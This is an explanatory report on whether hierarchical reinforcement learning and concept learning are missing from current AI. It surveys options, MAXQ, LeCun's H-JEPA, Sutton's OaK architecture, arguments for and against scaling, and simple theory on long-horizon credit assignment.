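# Are hierarchical reinforcement learning and concept learning missing ingredients for human-level agents?

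## What hierarchical control and concept learning are

Hierarchical reinforcement learning and concept learning are long-standing lines of AI research. Hierarchical reinforcement learning concerns agents that make decisions at several levels of detail, so that one choice, such as "take the train", governs many smaller ones. Concept learning studies how an agent acquires categories, such as "ticket" or "open door", that it can apply to new cases. People do both. Some researchers, including Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, have proposed agent designs built around planning at several timescales. Others expect such abilities to emerge from existing training methods given more computation and data.

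### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ, usually a little under 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004.

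Everyday tasks can take far more than a thousand steps. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes a traveller who decides whether a journey to a distant city is worth the expense, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone receiver. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of the loop of states, actions and rewards.) Suppose this traveller books a flight, packs, rides to the airport and walks to the gate, and learns there that the ticket is for the following day. The mistake was a single click made three weeks and tens of thousands of movements before the last footstep.

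Credit assignment is working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, and the horizon is the number of steps between the click and the gate. For an agent that decides one keystroke or footstep at a time, the horizon is tens of thousands of steps. Counted in stages (book, pack, ride, walk), it is about four.

Researchers call an agent flat if it chooses every basic action at a single level, with no built-in subgoals or skills. *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, published in The Gradient, explains that in flat methods, information about a reward has to spread backward along the whole path that led to it, so longer paths take longer to learn. Still, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, that basic actions alone are always enough to express an optimal policy. The case for hierarchy is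 therefore that it could reduce the experience and computation an agent needs to find good behaviour. Those who expect computation to keep getting cheaper could reply that this reduction will matter less over time.

Self-play is RL in which the agent's opponents or partners are copies or past versions of itself. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) contains a small, complete example. One agent plays both sides of a two-player game for a million steps and receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The researchers save a copy of the agent every 250,000 steps. The agent first plays against a random player, then faces a randomly chosen earlier copy in each new game. Self-play is attractive because the opponents improve along with the agent and nobody has to supply examples of good play.

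### Options and the other early forms of hierarchy

Hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL) adds a higher level that picks subgoals or skills and a lower level that carries them out. The usual formal unit is the option, which Sutton and colleagues define as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option can start.
- π, the option's policy, gives the probability of each basic action in each state while the option runs.
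- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. I restricts the option to states in which a door is present, the agent follows π to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and β ends the option when the agent recognises that the door has opened. The agent selects the option in a state in I and takes an action from π. It then checks β in the resulting state, and either ends the option or takes another action from π. When the option ends, the agent selects a new one.

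A basic action is also an option, one that always stops after one step. This lets a higher-level policy choose among basic actions and longer skills, and makes options an extension of ordinary RL. An option can also depend on what has happened since it started, so it can have a time limit that keeps the agent from trying to open a locked door forever.

Temporal abstraction means treating a sequence of many actions as one unit. Klissarov and colleagues note that it can reduce hundreds of basic steps to a handful of decisions. They also give the standard example of its drawback, a door that sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A rigid door-opening skill will fail on this door, while an agent free to vary every movement might get through.

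Options were one of four forms that HRL took in the 1990s. In their early use, they were ready-made skills that the agent learned to choose among. In feudal learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), a "manager" module sets a task for the module below it and rewards that module for completing the task, even if this does not help the manager. With hierarchical abstract machines, which Parr and Russell described in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1997), a programmer writes a partial program for the agent and marks the choices that the agent must learn to make. MAXQ, which Dietterich set out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, first a technical report in 1997, divides a task into subtasks. It also divides the forecast of future reward into the reward expected from the current subtask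 and the reward expected from the rest of its parent task.

These methods could speed up learning a great deal. In a grid world of about 3,600 states, Parr and Russell found that a standard flat learner needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level their method reached in 270,000. In Dayan and Hinton's maze of 32 by 32 squares, their feudal system started out slower than the flat learner because many of its low-level moves failed to carry out higher-level orders. It later overtook the flat learner because a high-level choice could send the agent straight to another region of the maze. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the gap matters less than the pattern of a slow start followed by a lead.

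A person supplied some or all of the structure in all of this work. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters by hand. Parr and Russell say that their speedup reflects the knowledge they put in. Dietterich requires the programmer to provide the hierarchy and hopes that later research will automate this. So the early results are good evidence that an agent benefits from being given a suitable hierarchy, but they don't show whether it could find one itself.

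Researchers now call that problem option discovery, and it is hard. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a task's structure can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. The extra effort is worthwhile when the agent will face many related tasks and can reuse what it found. They also argue that the learning algorithm, not the agent's architecture, makes a system hierarchical. On their view, a single neural network with no separate parts for skills may still hold options implicitly in its parameters. If they are right, examining a system's architecture is not enough to determine whether it has learned a hierarchy.

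### Three abilities under the name "concept learning"

*A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks* (Singaravadivelan and Langley, 2026) defines a concept as a cognitive structure that picks out a set of things or situations and characterises them by their regularities. Concepts let an agent treat a new case like old ones. The term is broad. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) counts thirteen different operations that people and machines perform with concepts, and arguments about AI often conflate three abilities that are worth distinguishing.

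The least demanding task is sorting cases by a concept the agent already has. In Shani's running example, the zebra, this means recognising a new animal at the local zoo as a zebra. A related step is extending the concept to a subspecies the agent has never seen.

Learning a concept from a few examples requires more. A child who has seen two or three pictures labelled "zebra" has to work out which features matter. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) cites experiments in which nine-month-olds did something similar, generalising from very few examples. In the zebra case, though, someone else has already decided that zebras are a category worth having.

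Inventing a concept means grouping cases without labels that mark the correct grouping. Cobweb, a 1987 program on which Singaravadivelan and Langley build, does this by taking cases one at a time and sorting each down a tree of categories. At every branch, it can put the case in an existing category, start a new one, merge two or split one. It picks the option that scores best on a measure that favours categories whose members resemble each other and differ from those of neighbouring categories. It is harder to define what makes an invented concept good rather than arbitrary. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that good concepts are new, stable and reusable.

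A current model trained on most of what people have written already has a word for nearly every category a tester could think of. Accurately sorting examples into those categories is therefore weak evidence that it can do the harder task of inventing new ones.

### Where the two ingredients meet

An agent needs a concept of a door to use the door-opening option. It has to recognise that a door is present to apply the option's initiation set, and that the door is open to apply its termination condition. Luo states the general link in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 lecture at McGill University: a subgoal induces the stopping rule of the option that pursues it.

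A common method of option discovery finds bottlenecks, which are states that an agent must pass through to reach a new region, such as the doorway between two rooms. For each bottleneck, it creates an option that is rewarded for reaching exactly that state and then stops. In its simplest form, such an option is useless in another building, because the state it was trained to reach does not exist there. If its goal were the concept "door open" instead of a single state, the same skill could apply to doors the agent has never touched.

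Singaravadivelan and Langley make a similar point about knowledge in general. They consider concepts alongside "chunks", which are familiar arrangements of parts. They argue that a system that generalises without composing can store knowledge at only one level, while a system that composes without generalising cannot use its compositions in new situations. A long skill built from shorter ones is much like a chunk, and an agent needs concepts to use it in new situations.

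Dietterich's experiments with MAXQ give the connection some support. In each subtask, the learner could ignore irrelevant parts of the state. For example, the best route to a place does not depend on what a robot is carrying. With this abstraction, MAXQ learned substantially faster than flat learning. Without it, MAXQ did about as well as Parr and Russell's learning algorithm, or worse. Dividing the task had its full benefit only when the learner could also treat different situations as the same. However, a human designed the subtasks, so the experiment does not show that an agent can find the right things to ignore.

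### What counts as human level, and what counts as scaling

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for assessing artificial general intelligence, offers a usable standard for "human-level". It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes comparing a system on each faculty with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper-secondary education. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone. In this report, a human-level agent is a system that reaches at least the median on every faculty and can use those faculties to carry out long tasks on its own,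 such as arranging a whole trip. This report adds the second condition because Burnell and colleagues say that tests of separate faculties cannot replace tests on complete pieces of work.

The framework lists concept formation under learning, alongside reinforcement learning, and planning under executive functions. It does not list hierarchy, because it measures what a system accomplishes, not how. An agent that could not form concepts would therefore fall short by definition, while one with no hierarchy in its design could still meet the standard.

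"Scaling" means giving much the same training method more computation, data or parameters, but the method being scaled has changed since 2019. The leading examples of scaled-up self-play then were OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. *SPADE* (2026) traces this line of work back to the backgammon program TD-Gammon. Today's method usually starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. RL follows, on tasks whose results a computer can check. Each token, a word or piece of a word, counts as one action. In the standard form described in *DéjàQ* (2026), the model receives a reward of 1 if its finished answer passes the check and 0 if not, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

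*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of task that qualify: mathematics, code that must pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. Games qualify because a computer can check who won, which makes classic self-play closely related to the newer method. Researchers also use self-play within the newer method. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a system in which one model alternates between setting tasks and solving them, and notes that most such work stays with code and mathematics, where automatic checks are reliable. According to *MInTRL* (2026), researchers have also extended the method to agents that use tools over long horizons. A training program of this kind could check whether the traveller's booking went through, but that would not show whether the trip was worth taking.

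A game-playing agent trained purely by self-play gets its concepts, if it has any, from the game. A language model has already learned a vast number of human concepts and plans from text before RL begins, so its success does not show that trial and error alone would have produced hierarchical control or concept learning.

### Three readings of "missing"

People who say that hierarchy or concept learning is missing from current AI may mean quite different things.

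The built-in reading is that designers must give a human-level agent dedicated parts, such as separate levels of control or a mechanism for creating and storing concepts. A strong version requires the programmer to supply the hierarchy itself, as in MAXQ, while a weaker version requires only a procedure for discovering one. A human-level agent without any such parts would refute this reading.

On the beyond-scaling reading, an ordinary network could learn the ingredient, but not through more of the same training. The agent would need a different objective or different experience, such as rewards for reaching subgoals it has set itself. Klissarov and colleagues treat hierarchy as a property of the algorithm, so a single undivided network trained hierarchically could satisfy this reading while contradicting the built-in one. If flat agents developed reusable skills and new concepts as their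 training increased, that would be evidence against the beyond-scaling reading.

On the not-yet reading, today's systems lack the ingredient or have a weak form of it, and scaling will probably supply the rest. If so, the gap should shrink as computation and data increase. If it stayed the same size through several generations of much larger systems, that would be strong evidence against this reading.

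All three readings are compatible with the simpler claim that the ingredients are useful. When a hierarchical learner beats a flat one given the same amount of experience, as in Parr and Russell's grid world, the result is evidence that hierarchy is useful, but it doesn't show which reading is right. The right reading may also differ between the ingredients, or between the abilities called concept learning. Sorting things by known concepts could come easily from scaling, while inventing new concepts might not.

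## Why some researchers think scaling is not enough, and why others disagree

The best-known sceptics of scaling disagree about what it leaves out. Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun argue from the length of human plans, while Brenden Lake, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes argue from concepts. Richard Sutton has designed an agent that would create its own skills and concepts, but defenders of scaling often quote one of his essays. Some of these arguments are older than capable language models, so it matters which parts these researchers still defend.

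### Russell: too many decisions to plan one by one

Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019) that human-level AI still needed breakthroughs. He named four in a getAbstract interview about the book, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*: real understanding of language, a system's control over its own thinking, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and planning over long time scales. He considered the last the most important.

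Russell said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but that driving to work involves tens of millions of motor control decisions. People handle this by thinking at dozens of levels, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project or a career. Machines were mostly unable to create such levels, so they could not make the kinds of plans people make. According to *Human Compatible*, researchers already knew how to plan with a hierarchy of actions that somebody had supplied, but not how a robot that can only send currents to its motors might discover that "standing up" is something it can do.

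The comparison with AlphaGo is weaker evidence than it seems, because a driver reacts to most of those millions of moments without planning them. A flat agent with good reactions could do the same, much as OpenAI Five played long games of Dota 2 with no built-in levels of control. Russell's argument is stronger where an early choice has a specific consequence much later, such as booking a ticket for the wrong day, which good reactions at the airport gate can't fix.

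In an interview with Carnegie Council (2020), Russell had no doubt that the technology of the time would fall short of human intelligence unless researchers solved several open problems, including how to make decisions over long timescales and how to build concepts on top of concepts. By February 2026, he was defending a similar conclusion on other grounds. He said in Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* (2026), "I've never really bought into this scaling argument."

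Stellar Moments' *We're Still Several Major Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026) summarises the newer argument. Neural networks are circuits of connected elements, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. Programs can express far more than circuits can. For example, a short program can repeat an instruction as many times as needed, while a circuit needs extra elements for each repetition. Russell also points out that current systems may need billions of examples to learn something a person learns from four or five. He concludes that scaling has hidden the limits of circuits without removing them.

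There are reasonable replies to both points. One pass through a network is a circuit, but a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back is running a loop, and it can also write and run ordinary programs. A person who learns from five examples also draws on years of experience, so the fairer comparison is with a pretrained model, which can often learn a new category from a few examples in its prompt.

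Russell's argument depends on "missing" meaning that scaling alone won't supply these ingredients. His 2026 argument also leans towards the view that they must be built in, because he wants machinery that works more like a program. It would count against his view if a neural network, given more of today's training, invented useful high-level actions in an environment that nobody had described to it.

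### LeCun: detailed predictions do not last

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) explains why a planner would need several levels of abstraction. To plan, an agent needs a world model, a learned predictor of what will follow from an action. A driver who knows how the wheel and pedals will move can predict the car's path over the next few seconds. Over half an hour, the exact path depends on traffic lights, pedestrians and other cars, so the driver cannot predict it. The driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive, because that forecast leaves out the unpredictable details.

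LeCun concludes from this that an agent has to describe the world more coarsely the further ahead it looks. If it can predict only in full detail, its forecasts become useless well before the end of a long plan.

His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present situation into a compact internal description, and another does the same for a later situation. A third network learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. Training measures the error in the predicted description rather than in every pixel, so the system can drop details such as the flutter of leaves. Training also has to penalise uninformative descriptions, because otherwise the system could make prediction trivial by giving all situations the same description. The hierarchical version, H-JEPA, stacks these predictors. The upper level predicts further ahead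 in less detail and plans a series of intermediate states, each of which becomes a goal for the level below.

In talks since 2023, LeCun has made a second argument, aimed at language models. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The argument now looks weaker than it did in 2023, because models that check their work and backtrack violate the second assumption, and they often do better with longer chains of reasoning.

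The argument from driving does not depend on that formula. It applies best to video and robotics, where the raw data is full of unpredictable detail. Writers have already left most of that detail out of text. "Take a taxi to the airport" describes a half-hour trip in six words, and a model that predicts text one token at a time can still produce a plan made of such sentences.

LeCun thinks scaling is not enough, but his H-JEPA design builds in only a little structure. It has separate levels and learns what they represent. If a model trained to predict every pixel or token could make reliable long plans in the physical world, that would be strong evidence against his position. LeCun has since left Meta and, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, bet $1 billion on world models instead of bigger chatbots.

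### Lake and colleagues: new concepts from old parts

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, compares how people and machines learn the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between ice floes to collect pieces of an igloo. After about 924 hours of play, DeepMind's DQN, a flat RL agent, still scored far below a professional tester who had practised for two hours. Lake and his colleagues also imagined changing the goal, such as to finishing with the lowest possible score. A person could adapt at once, but the agent would need retraining because its policy was tied to the original reward.

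Their explanation is that people build models out of reusable parts. Someone new to Frostbite already understands objects, obstacles and goals, and only has to work out how this game combines them. So Lake and his colleagues argue that a machine that learns like a person needs compositionality (making new representations by combining old ones), a grasp of causes, and the ability to use earlier learning to learn faster. They leave open whether people are born with the basic parts or acquire them early.

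The Frostbite results are dated. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, an agent that beat the usual human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But EfficientZero learns a model of each game and plans with it, so its success fits the view of Lake and his co-authors at least as well as the case for scaling.

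Lake's own later work weakens the claim that the ability to combine concepts must be built into a network. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard neural network on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing. The network had no special parts for handling symbols, yet it learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did. Because this training was specially designed, the result still leaves open the claim that scaling alone is not enough. That claim would also fail if models gained the same ability from ordinary training as they grew.

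### Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes: where did the concepts come from?

Human experts can usually do impressive things because they can form ideas that would also serve them in unfamiliar territory. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Benson-Tilsen, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that we can't safely infer the same ability from a language model's performance, because the model learned from text in which people had already formed the ideas. Training can therefore reproduce the results of human concept creation without reproducing the process, and more training of that kind may just reproduce more results.

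In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen treated the fact that language models had produced few important new concepts, given how much they know, as important evidence that they lack the process. This is a fair test, though new systems can quickly change the result. It is also hard to score, because most human inventions combine existing ideas too, and a critic can always describe a machine's new concept as a recombination.

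Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, points out that groups of people with much the same brains as ours went from having no writing to building spacecraft without any training data from outside humanity. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he breaks this kind of autonomous learning into generating new ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them without limit. Self-play has all three within the game of Go, because the rules determine who won. Pretraining on text does not have all three, because it rewards a model for matching what people wrote. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that AI researchers have not yet found, and that language models are not a version of it.

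Comparing machines with human history favours humans, because building civilisation took billions of people and tens of thousands of years, and a typical adult never invents a field of science. A machine could match that adult without being able to rebuild civilisation. Also, at least in mathematics and code, language models are now trained with RL on tasks that a computer can check, so some of their training selects for something other than matching human text.

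Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both hold that scaling alone is not enough, but neither view requires designers to build in levels of control. Benson-Tilsen's view would be in doubt if larger models steadily produced new concepts that researchers found useful and adopted. Byrnes's would be in doubt if a group of language-model agents, cut off from new human writing, kept building on its own earlier discoveries for a long time.

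### Sutton's OaK: making skills and concepts in one loop

Sutton, who co-invented options, joins the two ingredients in a single design. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, set out twelve steps towards an agent that learns from ordinary experience, and the eleventh is an architecture called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives its central loop:

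1. Construct a feature. A feature is an internal signal that measures something about the agent's situation, such as how far a door is open. The agent makes new features by combining old ones and ranks them by how useful they prove.
2. Pose a subtask. For each of the highest-ranked features, the agent sets itself the problem of reaching a state where that feature is high.
3. Learn an option. By trial and error on the subtask, the agent learns how to act and when to stop.
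4. Learn a model of the option. Given a starting state, the model predicts the state in which the option will end and the total reward along the way. It skips everything in between.
5. Plan with the model. The agent imagines the outcomes of different options, judges how good they are, and improves its policies accordingly.

In the second step, the quantity that the agent maximises in a subtask can be written as r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + b·f(s_T), where T is the time step at which the option stops, f(s_T) is the strength of the feature at that point and b sets the size of the bonus. Because the ordinary rewards still count, a robot carrying coffee to a door has a reason not to spill it on the way, which it would lack if its only reward were for opening the door.

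If the model of an option is never useful in planning, an OaK agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a new feature in their place. The agent thus uses planning to test which concepts are worth keeping. It builds new features from the useful ones, so it could in principle work up from muscle movements to airline travel without anyone specifying the levels.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that an agent has to do this for itself after deployment. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents just as complex. Whatever an agent learns in advance is therefore a rough approximation that will fail somewhere, and the agent must keep learning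 about the part of the world it is in. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Javed said that the skill of forming new abstractions, learning world models with them and planning was "totally missing" from current systems.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, pointed out that assistants already store memories and learn from their context. Javed replied that context changes only the model's state. He gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk at all, and over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. He thinks a machine would have to change its weights to relearn something so basic. He accepted that Cursor, a coding tool, updates the weights of some of its models from its users' data, but it does so in large batches drawn from many people.

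Sutton went further and said that the field had no instances of an agent learning a model and then planning with it. That is too strong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of Go, chess and Atari games in 2019 and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on "self-discovered abstractions". MuZero partly fits even the narrower description, since it learned its own internal descriptions of states, but it lacked abstraction over time because its model predicted one move at a time.

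Nobody has shown that OaK works at scale. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton said that he had no large-scale examples, mainly because the architecture needs reliable continual learning, which the field does not yet have (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Standard networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on a stream of new experience. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move, and continually adding new random units that training can incorporate or leave unused.

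In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes its long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. The Next Web reports that the lab's first research post presents a method called NetworkIDBD. In a test on noisy data, the method learned a real pattern, while the standard training method fit the noise. This is progress on continual learning, but it doesn't test the rest of the loop.

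Javed expects results on this path to get worse before they get better, and he thinks large labs with products to maintain won't take it for that reason. He may be right, but then weak early results would be little evidence against the approach. OaK depends on the claim that scaling is not enough, and on the weaker form of the claim that skills must be built in, which requires designers to supply only a procedure for discovering them. The clearest evidence against OaK would be a network without such a procedure that, with more training, planned well in new environments using skills and concepts it had formed itself.

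### The case for scaling

The historical argument comes from Sutton himself, who reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) and repeatedly found the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps for a while but then holds the system back. Eventually a more general method that exploits cheap computation outperforms it. Chess programs based on massive search beat those based on human insight into the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, programmers used to design systems to look for edges, but networks now learn what to look for.

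By analogy, nobody should have to tell an agent to look for subgoals. This is a good reason to doubt the strong built-in reading, in which a programmer supplies the hierarchy, but it is much weaker evidence on whether today's training is sufficient. In Sutton's cases, search and learning succeeded only after "a means was found to put [computation] to good use", and finding the means often took a new algorithm. His history supports methods that improve with computation, but it doesn't settle whether next-token prediction followed by RL is the right one.

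Other writers have tried to explain why hierarchy and concepts would appear without anyone designing them. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a large network trained on enough varied problems will develop sophisticated abilities because they are the easiest way to do well on all of them. A network can solve a few tasks with a separate trick for each, but as the tasks multiply, learning something reusable becomes easier than storing all the tricks. On this view, an agent that has to open many kinds of door will learn to represent "door" and "open" because that makes its training task easier.

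*Reward is Enough* (2021) makes the corresponding argument for RL. Its authors are David Silver and all three inventors of options, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They propose that abilities such as perception and memory serve the pursuit of reward, so an agent that pursues reward well enough in a rich environment will acquire them. A squirrel, for example, has to see, move, remember where it hid its nuts and cope with rivals to get as much food as possible. The argument's weak point is that it gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need to learn to pursue reward that well. Someone can accept the argument and still think that flat RL would take far too long to discover long plans, in which case better learning algorithms would be necessary.

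Another reply is that language models don't have to discover these things, because people have written them down. Alfred Lin, the other interviewer in the Sequoia Capital conversation, observed that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years. But the stock of knowledge has changed, and a child gets it much faster from school than from experience. The same could be true of a model. Recipes, itineraries and project plans are already organised into stages, and a model that predicts such text well has to keep track of the current stage and what should come next.

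This is the strongest reply to Russell's original list, since it removes the need to discover a hierarchy of actions for any activity people have described. It also suits a modest standard of human level, because the median adult learned most concepts from other people. Javed accepts that agents should learn from human culture, but objects that paradigm shifts require abstractions the culture does not contain. His stronger example is elite athletes, who often have private terms for precise things they do with their bodies, or no terms at all. Ordinary people also invent such concepts when they get good at a craft, and text is a poor source for them.

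Sutton's own objection is that human text is finite. He considers language models an example of the bitter lesson because they use enormous computation, but also a counterexample because they rely on human knowledge that will eventually limit them. Labs try to get past that limit with synthetic data, which Sutton calls "a big mistake". Huang asked why labs could not use measured improvement to decide which synthetic data is good. Javed answered that engineers still choose what to generate, and asked who would design the data for a drone that navigates by echolocation before any human expert knew how to do it. His point applies less to RL in mathematics and code, where a model can produce its own attempts and have them checked automatically, although people still decide which tasks to set and what counts as success.

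Researchers who expect these ingredients to emerge with scale can accept that they are weak today. Those who think pretraining already supplies them may deny that anything is missing. Both groups should expect performance to keep improving on long plans and on concepts that do not appear in the training text. If models improved only on familiar kinds of task, that would be strong evidence against both views.

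### How Sutton can hold both views

Sutton's two positions are consistent because, in the bitter lesson, he still wanted researchers to build in some structure, not just wait for more computation. He objected to building in the contents of minds, such as ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because their complexity is endless. He wanted researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can find this complexity. In the 2026 interview he again said that AI needs fancy algorithms, but they must scale with computation.

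In principle, OaK fits that description. It contains a procedure for constructing features, turning them into subtasks and discarding the ones that do not help, but no built-in skill for opening doors or concept of a door. With more computation, it could run the procedure on more features. The Tech reports that Sutton hopes the core of such an agent could fit in about five pages of code. The MAXQ method does not fit the description, because a programmer divides the task.

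*The Bitter Lesson* also warns against building in "how we think we think", which OaK arguably does, since it is partly a theory of how we think. In the MIT lecture, Sutton defended the idea that an agent should create its own subtasks by showing a video of a baby trying out one toy after another, and he called the idea an insight into what our mental life is like. A defender of scaling could say that options and subtasks are like the hand-designed edge detectors once used in computer vision, a sensible human guess about the form of a solution that a less constrained network will eventually do better without. To answer that, Sutton would have to show that OaK gains more from added computation than a flat agent does, and he cannot run that comparison until continual learning works.

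## What theory says about long tasks and subgoals

The argument for hierarchy starts from the claim that long tasks are very hard for a flat agent. Researchers have worked out mathematically, for simplified settings, how hard these tasks are and how much subgoals help. Their results give good support to the view that hierarchy is useful, but much weaker support to the view that a capable agent must have it.

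### Searching for a long sequence

Suppose an agent has four possible actions at each step and gets a reward only if it performs one particular sequence of 20 actions. If it picks actions at random, it succeeds about once in 4²⁰ tries, or roughly a trillion. If it instead has four skills, each five steps long, that together make up the correct sequence, it has to make only four choices among four skills, so random search succeeds about once in 4⁴ = 256 tries.

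The agent also has to learn the skills. If it gets a signal whenever it completes one of the right five-step pieces, it can find each piece by random search in about 4⁵ = 1,024 short tries, or about 4,100 for all four, instead of a trillion tries. Without such a signal, the agent can't tell the four useful pieces from the other 1,020. It could keep all 1,024 as skills, but then it would have to choose the right one four times in a row. That leaves 1,024⁴ = 4²⁰ possible sequences, as many as without skills, because the saving comes entirely from knowing which pieces matter.

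A wrong set of skills can be worse than none. If one of the four is wrong and the agent can use only skills, it will never succeed. It is safer to keep the basic actions as well, but this gives the agent more to choose from at every decision:

| Choices at each decision | Average tries per success |
|---|---|
| 4 actions | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 right skills | 256 |
| 4 right skills and 4 actions | about 4,100 |
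| 3 right skills, 1 useless skill and 4 actions | about 17 million |
| 4 useless skills and 4 actions | about 10¹⁸ |

If three of the four skills are right, the search is still about 65,000 times shorter than with actions alone, but if all four are useless, it is about a million times longer. A bad hierarchy can hurt exploration in practice too. Klissarov and colleagues cite experiments from 2008 in which a badly matched one led to "pathologically bad exploration".

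Random search is a weak baseline, though. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a test task that works like a combination lock. Its states form a line, and in each state the right action moves the agent one place forward, while a wrong one sends it back to the start. If the lock has 20 states and four actions, an agent that recognises each state and remembers which actions failed there will make at most three mistakes per state, or 60 in all, without any skills. It would need the trillion tries only if it learned nothing until the end of the sequence. The difficulty of a long task therefore depends on what the agent can observe along the way at least as much as on the number of steps.

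### How options shorten credit assignment

Sutton and colleagues define the value of an option much as flat RL defines the value of an action. If the agent makes the best available choice each time an option ends, the value satisfies

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k max Q(s′, o′)].

Q(s, o) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts option o in state s. The option runs for k steps, yields the rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′. The maximum is over the options o′ that the agent could start in s′, and E is the average over all random outcomes. For a basic action, k is 1 and the equation becomes the standard one for flat agents.

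A learner starts with a guess for each value and repeatedly replaces each guess with the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a 20-step task. With basic actions, the first round of updates changes only the value of the last step, the next round changes the value of the step before it, and the reward takes 20 rounds to affect the value of the first step. With five-step options, it takes four. For the traveller with the wrong ticket, the trouble at the gate could affect the value of the booking after about four rounds instead of tens of thousands.

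Options reduce the number of estimates between a choice and a later reward, but they do not make the agent more far-sighted. The factor γ^k still discounts the future by the number of steps that pass, so a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted by the same amount whether the agent reaches it through 1,000 actions or ten options.

That number matters because each update copies an estimate that may be wrong. Park and colleagues measured the effect on combination locks with two actions and between 256 and 4,096 states. They trained DQN, the flat agent from the Frostbite comparison, in two ways. The standard version updates each value from the estimate one step ahead. The other adds up 64 steps of reward before using an estimate, so errors have 1/64 as many chances to build up. Both versions had the same correct values to learn, but the standard one's performance fell faster as the locks got longer.

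The 64-step learner has no skills or subgoals, so this experiment is evidence for shortening the chain of estimates, and hierarchy is only one way to do that. (Park and colleagues also built a hierarchical method, SHARSA, on the same idea.) RL for language models usually avoids the chain by applying the result of the final check to every token of an answer. Errors then don't build up from copying estimates, but the one token that caused a failure is penalized the same as thousands of harmless ones.

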